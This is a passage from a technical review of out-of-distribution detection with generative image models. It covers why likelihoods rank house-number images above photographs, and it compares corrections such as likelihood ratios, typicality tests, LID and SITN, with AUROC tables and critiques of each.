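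Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition by letting the required number of samples vary from one distribution to another. Disjoint supports still aren't enough. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1 except for one number, and every outlier is that number. You can't tell which number is missing from samples of familiar inputs, or even from perfect knowledge of their probabilities, because removing one point leaves the probability of every interval unchanged. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a share α of inputs are outliers, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all pairs with disjoint supports. With 10% outliers this limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from never rejecting anything.

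Mild additional assumptions make reliable detection possible. If the supports are at least a known distance τ apart, a detector can accept every input within τ of a training example. This detector never accepts an outlier, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training set grows. If the supports are disjoint and there is a known limit on how abruptly the familiar density can change, a density threshold works, because the density must be low near any outlier. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have properties like these.

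Their density result supports Bishop's rule under conditions that may well hold for animals and house numbers. But it guarantees success only with enough data, and CIFAR-10 is small for a 3,072-dimensional space.

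## How do learned densities go wrong away from the training data?

A model trained on CIFAR-10 can generate convincing photographs and give high likelihoods to held-out ones even when its densities for images of house numbers are badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the likelihood paradox to estimation error, use a small example to show why inspecting samples and held-out likelihoods would not reveal the problem.

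### Large errors in small regions

Suppose a million familiar items are equally common and 10,000 unfamiliar items never occur. A perfect model gives each familiar item a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each unfamiliar item zero. Now take 1% of the probability evenly from the familiar items and share it out among the unfamiliar ones:

- Each familiar item now has 0.99/1,000,000, or 0.99 × 10⁻⁶.
- Each unfamiliar item now has 0.01/10,000, or 1 × 10⁻⁶.

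Every unfamiliar item is now likelier than every familiar one, so the AUROC of a likelihood threshold falls from 1 to 0. Yet the average negative log-likelihood of the familiar items rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256 nats (the paper prints 13.8255). With fewer unfamiliar items, an even smaller error is enough:

| Unfamiliar items | Probability moved | Average negative log-likelihood of familiar items |
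|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 13.8256 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13.8165 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 13.8156 |

With N familiar and M unfamiliar items, the unfamiliar items become individually more probable than the familiar ones once the misplaced share of probability exceeds M/(N + M). The samples hardly change, because how often the model generates unfamiliar items depends on their total probability, which is still small. In the last row, the model generates one once in 10,000 samples.

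Zhang and colleagues suspect that photographs and house numbers differ in a similar way, since far more combinations of pixels produce texture than smooth surfaces. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 may give house numbers very little total probability. Their log-likelihood averages about 1,020 bits higher under the Glow model trained on SVHN. If that gap were the same for every house number, their total probability under the CIFAR-10 model would be at most 2^(−1,020), because their total under the SVHN model can't exceed 1. The CIFAR-10 model would then generate a house number at most once in about 10^307 images, even though it gives a typical house number a likelihood about 2^3,300 times that of a typical photograph. Moving all of this probability to the photographs would improve the held-out likelihood by far too little to measure.

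Zhang and colleagues agree with defenders of the typical-set hypothesis that a region can have high density but little probability. However, they attribute the high density to model error rather than to the true distribution.

### What maximum likelihood penalises

Maximum likelihood penalises misplaced probability only because less is left for the real data, and this penalty is small. If a model misplaces a share ε of its probability and the rest keeps its proportions, the log-likelihood of every familiar image falls by −log(1 − ε). Misplacing 1% lowers it by 0.01 nats, and misplacing half lowers it by one bit, or about 0.0003 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. By contrast, if the model makes just 1% of the familiar images 1,000 bits too unlikely, the average log-likelihood falls by 10 bits. Zhang and colleagues note that, with limited data, maximum likelihood therefore favours distributions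 that are too spread out.

The training signal shows the same imbalance. Write the model as p_θ(x) = exp(s(x))/Z, where s(x) is a score for each image and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If training could adjust each score separately, the average log-likelihood would change with s(x) at the rate

p_data(x) − p_θ(x)

For an image that never occurs, p_data(x) is zero, so the pressure on its score is downward and equal to the probability the model already gives the image. The total pressure on all the house numbers is at most about 2^(−1,020) under the assumption above. A real network can't adjust each score separately, because the same weights affect every image. The scores of house numbers therefore depend almost entirely on what the network learns from photographs, including how to predict a pixel from its neighbours.

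### Training the same networks to reject chosen outliers

Adding a direct penalty changes the result. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST with two objectives, using five random starting points for each. The first was maximum likelihood, and the second also penalized the likelihood of MNIST digits.

| Training | Average log-likelihood of clothing | AUROC against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
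| Maximum likelihood | −1,550 | 0.097 |
| Maximum likelihood with a penalty on digits | −1,562 | 1.000 |

The loss of 12 nats is about 0.02 BPD, so the same architecture can fit clothing almost as well while assigning low likelihood to digits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such solutions exist but that training this architecture with maximum likelihood and gradient-based optimization doesn't find them. The loss is small but much larger than the mathematical minimum, perhaps because lowering the likelihood of digits also changes weights that the network uses for clothing.

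The training included the digits, so this result is evidence about what the network can represent rather than a general fix. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that a flow trained to reject house numbers didn't learn to reject faces. Outlier exposure for classifiers also depends on which outliers the training includes.

A closer fit doesn't always improve detection, as the fully connected version of Glow showed. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models detect outliers as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better, especially when the outliers differ in meaning from the training data. But in tests by Nalisnick and colleagues, stopping training early didn't make the plain likelihood work for detection.

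### Data that fill only a few dimensions

These errors can arise even when a density exists for the model to learn. But images may occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all pixel values, in which case no such density exists. As an extreme case, three numbers completely describe an image of a single colour, so such images form a three-dimensional set inside a 3,072-dimensional space. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) shows that when data lie on a manifold, maximum likelihood can find the manifold but learn the wrong distribution on it, which the paper calls manifold overfitting.

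Their simplest example has data at only two points, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model is a mixture of two narrow Gaussians centred on those points, with standard deviation σ and a weight w on the one at −1. If the Gaussians barely overlap, the average log-density of the data is

0.3 log w + 0.7 log(1 − w) − log σ − ½ log 2π

With the correct weight of 0.3 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.77. With a badly wrong weight of 0.8 and σ = 0.05, it is 0.88, so the wrong model has the higher likelihood. For any fixed σ, the correct weight gives the highest likelihood. But correcting the weight here gains only 0.58 nats, while narrowing the Gaussians can raise the likelihood without limit.

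Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove more generally that, for any smooth distribution on a suitably regular surface, some sequence of models approaches that distribution while their densities grow without limit everywhere on the surface and shrink to zero away from it. This holds even if the distribution differs from the true one, so a very high likelihood doesn't show that a model has learned how common different images are.

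Manifold overfitting is harder to detect than ordinary overfitting. A model that memorises its training images gives held-out images low likelihoods, but under manifold overfitting, held-out images also lie on the manifold and receive the same high densities. The problem can persist even with unlimited data.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that training usually leads there. In one small test, a VAE gave the point at 1 a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.7. In another, the data lay on a circle and were densest on its right side. A model trained to learn an unnormalised log-density recovered the circle but put the highest density at the top.

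Digital images with uniform noise added don't lie exactly on a surface, and their average log-density has an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that a density concentrated very close to a surface is still hard to learn. To address this, they compress each image to 20 numbers and fit the density to those. They measured how accurately a likelihood threshold separated familiar from unfamiliar images, where guessing would score 50%. For clothing against digits, a flow's accuracy rose from 36.4% to 95.4% with one kind of compression. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose from 18.6% to 46.1%, still below guessing. Removing manifold overfitting may not explain all of the improvement, because compression also changes which features of the image the density describes.

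### High density, low dimension and little probability

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues use dimension to explain how a model can give images of house numbers high densities without generating them. They measure the local intrinsic dimension (LID) of the learned density, which is roughly the number of directions in which one can move away from an image without the density dropping sharply.

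Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, placed far apart. Suppose that 99.9% of the probability lies in a flat disc, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The other 0.1% lies in a needle, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. The LID is 2 in the disc and 1 in the needle. The density at the centre of the needle is about ten times that at the centre of the disc, yet only one sample in 1,000 comes from the needle.

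Probability is roughly density times volume, so the volume around each centre is its probability divided by its density. Here it is proportional to

ε³ (σ/ε)^LID

where σ = 1 is the large standard deviation and ε = 0.0001 the small one. Losing one dimension divides the volume by 10,000, which more than makes up for the tenfold density.

Kamkari and colleagues also show that, for more general densities, the probability within a small distance R of an image grows roughly in proportion to R^LID. Doubling R therefore quadruples the probability where the LID is 2 but only doubles it where the LID is 1. High likelihood with low LID suggests little probability near the image.

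This fits the asymmetry between datasets. If a model trained on house numbers gave high density to the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, the high-density region would have many dimensions and a large volume. It would therefore contain a lot of probability, and the model would generate such photographs. Dimension shows how a model can give images high density without generating them, but it doesn't explain why house numbers in particular get high density. Kamkari and colleagues rely on the earlier findings about local features to explain that.

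They estimate the LID from a trained model without examples of outliers. For a flow, they count the independent directions in which a small change in z noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and record the direction in which the model would move each noisy copy to make it more probable. These directions point back towards the surface, so the dimension of the surface is the number of pixel values minus the number of independent directions. They use the training images to set the cut-off between large and small changes.

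The detector rejects an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its LID is low. It gave these AUROCs:

| Training data | Outliers | Flow, likelihood | Flow, likelihood and LID | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, likelihood and LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
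| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The diffusion likelihood of 0.064 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is further evidence that diffusion models show a strong reversal on this pair.

Adding the LID turns the worst failures into good detection, which supports the geometric account. But the evaluation favours the new detector, which has two thresholds. Its AUROC uses the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, whereas in practice a user would have to fix both in advance, without seeing the outliers. Because the thresholds can be set to ignore the LID, the combined AUROC can't be lower than the AUROC for the likelihood alone, and in the last row the two are identical. Even with this advantage, the detector is weak on faces.

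### What lies in the densest regions

We can also look for the images to which a model gives its highest densities, rather than score existing images. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* does this by removing the noise from a partly noised image without the random steps of normal generation. On CIFAR-10, the result always had a higher likelihood than any of 512 ordinary samples from the same starting point. On models of larger images, starting with a lot of noise led to blank images, a moderate amount to cartoons, and a little to blurry pictures.

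The paper also tested blur directly on photographs of faces. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. The correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was 97%, but six in seven of the images in that calculation were blurred copies, which makes a strong correlation easier to get.

*Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025) found a similar pattern in EDM2, a diffusion model that works on compressed versions of ImageNet pictures. The correlation between negative log-density and file size peaked at 84%, when the model scored images mixed with about as much noise as signal. FLIPD, a newer estimate of local dimension from Kamkari and several of the same co-authors, had a correlation of only 29% with file size. This casts some doubt on local dimension as a measure of an image's complexity, but it isn't direct evidence against the detector,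 because the detector uses a different estimate and the comparison involved no outliers. The typical density also differed a good deal between familiar classes, such as foxes and whistles, so a density threshold would reject some classes more often than others.

Memorised training images don't seem to cause these differences. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to output the log-density itself, by fitting how that density changes with the image and the noise level. They report that the estimates don't depend on which images the network trained on, and that both density and local dimension vary strongly with image content.

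*Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) seems to contradict the findings on blur. It reports that its ImageNet model assigns higher densities to sharper test images than to blurrier ones. The evidence is a display of the images with the highest and lowest densities, but a sharp image can still be simple, like a crisp object on a plain background. Scoring the same photographs before and after blurring would show whether this model reverses the usual pattern.

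### Is the model wrong, or the test?

Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the cause of the paradox because models often give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than the samples they generate themselves. For example, a flow trained on FashionMNIST assigns higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to the clothing images it generates. A model's density is by definition exact for its own samples, so the outliers rank too high here even though the density is exact.

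That is good evidence that density can be the wrong test for some distributions. But these models assign some density to every image, while the true distribution of clothing may assign no density to digits. The models also fit their training data poorly in the same experiments, where generated samples almost always had lower likelihoods than real images from the training distribution. If a model matched its data, both would have the same range of likelihoods.

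The disagreement with Zhang and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. Kamkari and colleagues assume that the surfaces of familiar and unfamiliar images don't meet, so the true density on house numbers should be close to zero and a high learned density is an error. They reject the idea that the model fits badly overall, but Zhang and colleagues don't make that claim in their million-item example.

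Entropy doesn't settle the matter either. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that even a perfect density can be higher on a dataset with low entropy. In the million-item example, the entropies are log N and log M, so the gap between them also determines how much misplaced probability it takes to reverse the ranking. We would therefore expect a reversal on simple images both from a perfect model whose distribution includes those images and from a slightly wrong model whose distribution should exclude them.

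The better explanation probably depends on the outliers. House numbers seem impossible under a distribution of animals and vehicles, so model error is the more likely explanation for them, and a better model could in principle detect them. But real collections of photographs contain some blur, so even a perfect model might give a blurred face a higher density than a sharp one.

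## Can the likelihood be corrected into a reliable test?

Most attempts to correct the likelihood keep the trained model and change the score a detector computes from it. No score can catch every possible outlier, so each correction relies on an assumption about what the outliers will be like.

### Comparing two likelihoods

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) first trained an autoregressive model on DNA sequences from known classes of bacteria. Its likelihood separated these from sequences of other classes with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of G and C bases in a sequence, a background property that familiar and unfamiliar bacteria can share.

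To remove such effects, they treat an input as a background part and a semantic part, such as the sky and the airplane in a photograph, and assume that the two are independent. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model p_θ on the familiar data.
2. Replace a random share of the values in the training data, usually 10% to 20%, with other values, and train a second model p₀ of the same design on the result. The changes are meant to destroy the semantic patterns but leave the background statistics intact.
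3. Score each input by log p_θ(x) − log p₀(x), and reject low scores.

If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels. The best share of values to replace depends on the data. Ren and colleagues chose this share using outliers from a third dataset, such as pictures of letters when the test outliers were digits, though they say simulated outliers also work.

Serrà and colleagues use a general-purpose image compressor in place of the second model. If L(x) is the compressed size of an image in bits per value, their score is

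S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/D − L(x)

and high scores mark unfamiliar images. A compressor that needs b bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of 2^(−b), so this score also compares two likelihoods.

In an example with invented numbers, a model trained on animals and vehicles gives an image of a house number 2.4 BPD. The compressor reduces the image's 3,072 values to 1,152 bytes, which is 9,216 bits, or 3.0 bits per value. The corrected score is 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6. A photograph of a truck has 3.5 BPD and compresses to 5.5 bits per value, so its score is −2.0. The truck looks less familiar by likelihood alone, but the house number looks less familiar after the correction, because the model uses 2.0 fewer bits per value than the compressor on the truck and only 0.6 fewer on the house number. Serrà and colleagues suggest that any score above zero could count as OOD, but both images score below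 zero, so that threshold would miss the house number. It's safer to set the threshold using familiar images.

Both methods estimate the ratio p_OOD(x)/p(x), which gives the best possible detector when p_OOD is right. Ren and colleagues in effect assume that outliers resemble scrambled training data, and Serrà and colleagues assume that outliers are images the compressor encodes efficiently.

For Ren and colleagues' ratio, Serrà and colleagues list AUROCs of 0.997 for clothing against digits and 0.912 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Their own results for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, now mainly of historical interest, depend on the image format used for compression:

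| Outliers | Likelihood alone | Corrected with FLIF | Corrected with PNG | Corrected with JPEG 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.787 | 0.974 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.794 | 0.701 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.683 | 0.757 |

The correction fixes the worst failure but helps less with CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case. With PixelCNN++ instead of Glow, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.526 to 0.535. For clothing against digits, Glow reached 0.997 with FLIF but 0.493 with JPEG 2000, which is no better than guessing. One could choose FLIF without seeing any outliers, because it nearly always makes the smallest files, but it isn't always the best detector in the table.

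Serrà and colleagues also report that the score improves with larger Glow models, with AUROCs for house numbers rising from 0.765 to 0.783 to 0.950. They say all three results use PNG, but elsewhere they list 0.787 for the largest model with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF. Most of the apparent gain from size may therefore come from a change of compressor.

### Measuring distance from the usual value

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues assumes only that outliers have unusual likelihoods, whether high or low. For a batch of M inputs, the score is

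|average over the batch of [−log p(x)] − Ĥ|

where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the threshold, they draw 50 batches of the same size from held-out familiar images and take the 99th percentile of the scores.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of familiar batches. Averaging over a batch makes detection easier, but it requires all the images to come from the same source. The test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on CelebA, the test could not reliably detect CIFAR-10, because the likelihoods of the two datasets peaked at nearly the same value.

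The typical set is defined using the model's entropy, which one can estimate from images the model generates. When Nalisnick and colleagues did this for a Glow model trained on images of clothing, the test flagged none of the batches of letters, even with 25 images per batch. When they estimated the entropy from the training images instead, it flagged all of them. In practice, the test therefore compares an input's likelihood with those of the training images rather than the model's samples.

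Serrà and colleagues tried a version for single images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.845 against SVHN but 0.458 against CelebA, worse than the likelihood alone. (Their comparison of methods also lists 0.420 for the original typicality test on SVHN, but that figure is the share of two-image batches flagged, not an AUROC.)

Density-of-states estimation (DoSE), which Morningstar and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses several statistics instead of one. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, describe the version for flows. It takes the log-likelihood, the log-density of the hidden vector z and the volume term. A smooth one-dimensional density q_j is fitted to the training values of each statistic T_j, and the unfamiliarity score is

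−[log q₁(T₁(x)) + log q₂(T₂(x)) + log q₃(T₃(x))]

A house number whose total likelihood is ordinary can still stand out if its volume term is unusual. But because the densities are separate, the score can miss an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary.

### Looking for structure in the prediction errors

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, test the model's errors instead of its likelihood. Subtracting an autoregressive model's prediction from each value of an image and rescaling to unit variance gives a residual R_t. On familiar images, the residuals of a good model should be white noise, meaning that they are uncorrelated with one another. Wang and colleagues assume that outliers leave some unexplained structure behind, which they measure with a classical statistic:

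Q = d × (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + ⋯ + ρ_L²)

Here d is the number of values and ρ_l is the correlation between residuals l steps apart. High values of Q mark outliers. For images, Q includes only the values of l that link a pixel with those directly above and below it, because the other correlations mostly add noise.

This test can catch outliers that a typicality test misses. If the residuals repeat every two steps, the sum of their squares may be ordinary, but ρ₂ will be high. The test also requires only the average prediction to be accurate, not the whole density.

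The table gives AUROCs for deep autoregressive models and for a linear model, which is equivalent to fitting a single multivariate Gaussian to the pixels. TinyImageNet is a small version of ImageNet.

| Training data | Outliers | Deep, likelihood | Deep, white noise | Linear, likelihood | Linear, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
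| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The linear model shows the same reversals as the deep ones, so the likelihood paradox isn't limited to deep networks. With the white-noise test, the linear model also detects outliers better on average (0.90 compared with 0.84). Since a linear model can't recognise animals or digits, a detector can do well on these pairs using low-level differences alone.

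Wang and colleagues therefore built harder tests. In one, the familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the outliers from CIFAR-100, with overlapping classes removed. Both datasets were drawn from the same collection of web images, so their textures are similar. The white-noise test had an AUROC of 0.58 with the deep model and 0.60 with the linear one. Applying it to the errors of a VAE raised the AUROC to as much as 0.84. But this advantage disappeared on synthetic images, where the outliers belonged to two ImageNet classes and the familiar images were blends of the two. On one of these sets, subtracting compressed length failed completely with an autoregressive model, because the outliers were slightly more complex than the familiar images. Wang and colleagues suggest that detectors may have to be designed for each problem, using what is known about the likely outliers.

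### Disagreement between models

Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed a score based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC). It takes an ensemble of separately trained models and computes

average of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models

Low scores mark outliers, on the assumption that the models assign similar likelihoods to familiar inputs but different likelihoods to unfamiliar ones. The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of units, since switching from nats to bits multiplies the average log-likelihood by 1.44 but its variance by 2.08.

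The original results were AUROCs of 1.000 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.997 against CelebA. Nalisnick and colleagues couldn't reproduce them. With five Glow models, the scores of SVHN house numbers overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10 photographs, and neither a different optimiser nor early stopping changed this. Bomatter and colleagues used five newer flows and obtained AUROCs of 0.332 and 0.450 on the same two pairs. The flows' likelihoods differed no more on house numbers than on photographs. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that newer flows give more consistent likelihoods than Glow, but that wouldn't explain the earlier failure with Glow.

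### Refitting and upper layers

Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit introduced for VAEs in 2020, measures how much the model can improve by adjusting to a single input. The detector fine-tunes the model on the test image for a few steps and computes

log p(x; fine-tuned model) − log p(x; original model)

A large gain from fine-tuning marks an outlier. This assumes that the original model already fits familiar images nearly as well as it can. With invented numbers, if fine-tuning adds 20 nats for a truck and 200 for a house number, the detector rejects the house number, however high its original likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues note the drawback that every test image needs its own round of optimisation.

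Havtorn and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, use VAEs with several layers of hidden vectors, in which the lower layers tend to hold fine detail and the upper ones more abstract features. They compute the ELBO twice. The first calculation is the usual one, with the encoder inferring every layer from the image. In the second, the encoder infers only the layers above some level k, and the model generates the lower layers from those. The score is the difference:

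ELBO(x) − ELBO_{>k}(x)

For a familiar image, the model's upper layers should predict the details well, so the difference between the two bounds is small. A house number may have familiar edges and smooth areas, but the upper layers may not describe it well, so the second bound falls much further. The method therefore assumes that outliers differ from the training data in their abstract features, and that the upper layers have learned to represent those features.

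### Do the gains carry over to other pairs?

The early papers mostly tested pairs on which the likelihood was known to fail. Kim and Yoon reran several corrections on ten pairs, including some on which the likelihood already worked. All the scores use ResFlow, a normalizing flow built from residual networks. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Training data | Outliers | Likelihood | Compressed length | Typicality | Likelihood ratio |
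|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.878 | 0.795 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.446 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.702 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.972 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.942 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
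| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.183 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.087 |
| Average | | 0.613 | 0.773 | 0.841 | 0.694 |

All three corrections improve on the likelihood on average, but each falls below 0.5 on at least one pair. Two of them do badly when a model of digits is tested on clothing, a case the likelihood handles well. Subtracting compressed length lowers the scores of complicated images, which is the wrong direction when the outliers are more complicated than the training data.

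Results for the same method can also differ widely between papers. For CelebA against SVHN, Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 1.00 by subtracting compressed length with PixelCNN++, while Kim and Yoon got 0.80 and Bomatter and colleagues got 0.08. The results may differ because of the models or the way the photographs were shrunk, but none of the papers isolates a cause. Someone choosing a detector for a new dataset couldn't have relied on the original figures.

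### Adding more noise to less familiar images

Simple images gain their advantage partly from low entropy, and adding noise removes it. A detector can't add noise only to the outliers, because it doesn't know which images those are. Kim and Yoon's own method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), uses a second network to guess:

1. Pass the training images through a ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet, and store their features.
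2. For a test image, find λ, the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored ones.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the image.
4. Compute the flow's likelihood for the noisy image, and reject low values.

For example, a similarity of 0.95 leads to noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, while a similarity of 0.70 leads to a standard deviation of 0.12. The larger noise has about 2.6 more bits of entropy per value, enough to outweigh the higher likelihood that images of house numbers usually get.

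SPEM's AUROC was at least 0.92 on all ten pairs and averaged 0.983. But λ alone, without the flow, averaged 0.988 and equalled or beat SPEM on nine of the ten. Replacing the image with pure noise of the chosen strength worked about as well as adding noise to it. On these pairs, the flow does little more than measure the amount of noise set by the other network.

Kim and Yoon argue that the flow can help when the similarity λ is less informative, but they don't claim that SPEM outperforms λ. They tested this with SVHN as the training data, drawing artificial values of λ that gave an AUROC of about 0.76 on their own. With these values, SPEM reached between 0.78 and 0.82. But the flow's ordinary likelihood scores at least 0.995 on the same three pairs, so adding the noise destroyed most of the information the flow already had. The experiments support the entropy-based account of the paradox,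 but they give little reason to use the likelihood when good features are available.

### Testing whether an image maps to plausible noise

Bomatter and colleagues do not use the likelihood, although their generative model can provide one. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses a continuous normalizing flow, which turns noise into images by following a learned differential equation. Running the equation backwards turns an image into a vector z. If the flow is accurate, familiar images become standard Gaussian noise, so the 3,072 entries of a single z should look like independent draws from N(0, 1). SITN checks this in two ways.

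The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted entries z₍₁₎ ≤ ⋯ ≤ z₍D₎ with the cumulative distribution function Φ of the standard Gaussian:

A = −D − Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/D] × [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

The first statistic is large if the entries of z have the wrong average, spread or shape. The second detects correlations between entries, much like the white-noise test. It is the standard deviation of the power spectrum of z divided by the spectrum's mean. For white noise the ratio is 1, and repeating patterns raise it.

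SITN converts each statistic to its rank among held-out familiar images and takes the higher rank as the score. An image is therefore suspicious if it fails either check. The AUROCs, with older methods rerun on the same flows, were:

| Training data | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Compressed length | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
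| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

SITN is the only method here that stays above 0.5 on every pair, and it needs neither outliers nor a second network. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and fog, it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.59 for the likelihood. It was weakest on altered contrast, at 0.60.

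Faces remain hard for a model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect as unfamiliar, and large plain backgrounds cause false alarms. The flow fails to turn these backgrounds into proper noise, even in familiar photographs, so they remain visible in z. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is the cause.

The theory also guarantees only that, if the flow is accurate, outliers as a group don't produce standard Gaussian noise. An individual outlier may still map to a plausible z. Rotating every z leaves the Gaussian unchanged, so the rotated flow is just as accurate, but the rotation can hide or create correlations in an outlier's z. The test's success therefore depends on the particular mapping the network learns.

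SITN also guarantees an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, however poor the flow is. With 5,000 held-out images and a target of 5%, that limit is still about 20%, at 95% confidence. The measured rates on CIFAR-10 were much closer to their targets.

### Judging batches with a probabilistic circuit

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use more of the model than its final likelihood. A probabilistic circuit builds a complicated distribution from simple ones over single variables by repeatedly multiplying and averaging them. Each node of the circuit gives the exact likelihood of some subset of the variables. The method collects the likelihoods from selected nodes into a vector ℓ(x) and scores a batch by

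Δ = ‖average of ℓ(x) over the batch − μ‖

where μ is the average of ℓ(x) under the model. The circuit's structure allows an exact calculation of μ and of the covariance of ℓ(x), which together give an approximate threshold without any held-out data. The assumption is that outliers change the average likelihood of at least some nodes.

Bhumika K and colleagues trained each circuit on one class of data and used the other classes as outliers. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the averages over five tabular datasets were:

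| Batch size | Outlier batches detected, all nodes | Outlier batches detected, final likelihood | False alarms, all nodes | False alarms, final likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 27.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 54.2% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 77.4% | 17.8% | 44.6% |

The extra nodes help a lot with batches of ten or more, but the test is no better than chance on single rows. On black-and-white MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, the test detected 42% of single outliers, while a typicality test detected 62%. So far, the method works only with discrete data.

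Larger batches also make the circuit's own errors easier to detect. On full-size digits, which are harder to model, the test rejected 82% of batches of 1,000 familiar images. The test can only detect a mismatch between the batch and the model, and with enough images it detects one even between an imperfect model and the data it was trained on.

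## Can diffusion models detect unfamiliar inputs by how they denoise them?

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from its training images, so it may be worse at removing noise from other kinds of images. A detector can use this difference without computing a likelihood. It adds noise to an image, has the model restore it, and rejects the image as unfamiliar if the result differs too much from the original.

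### Restoring noisy or masked images

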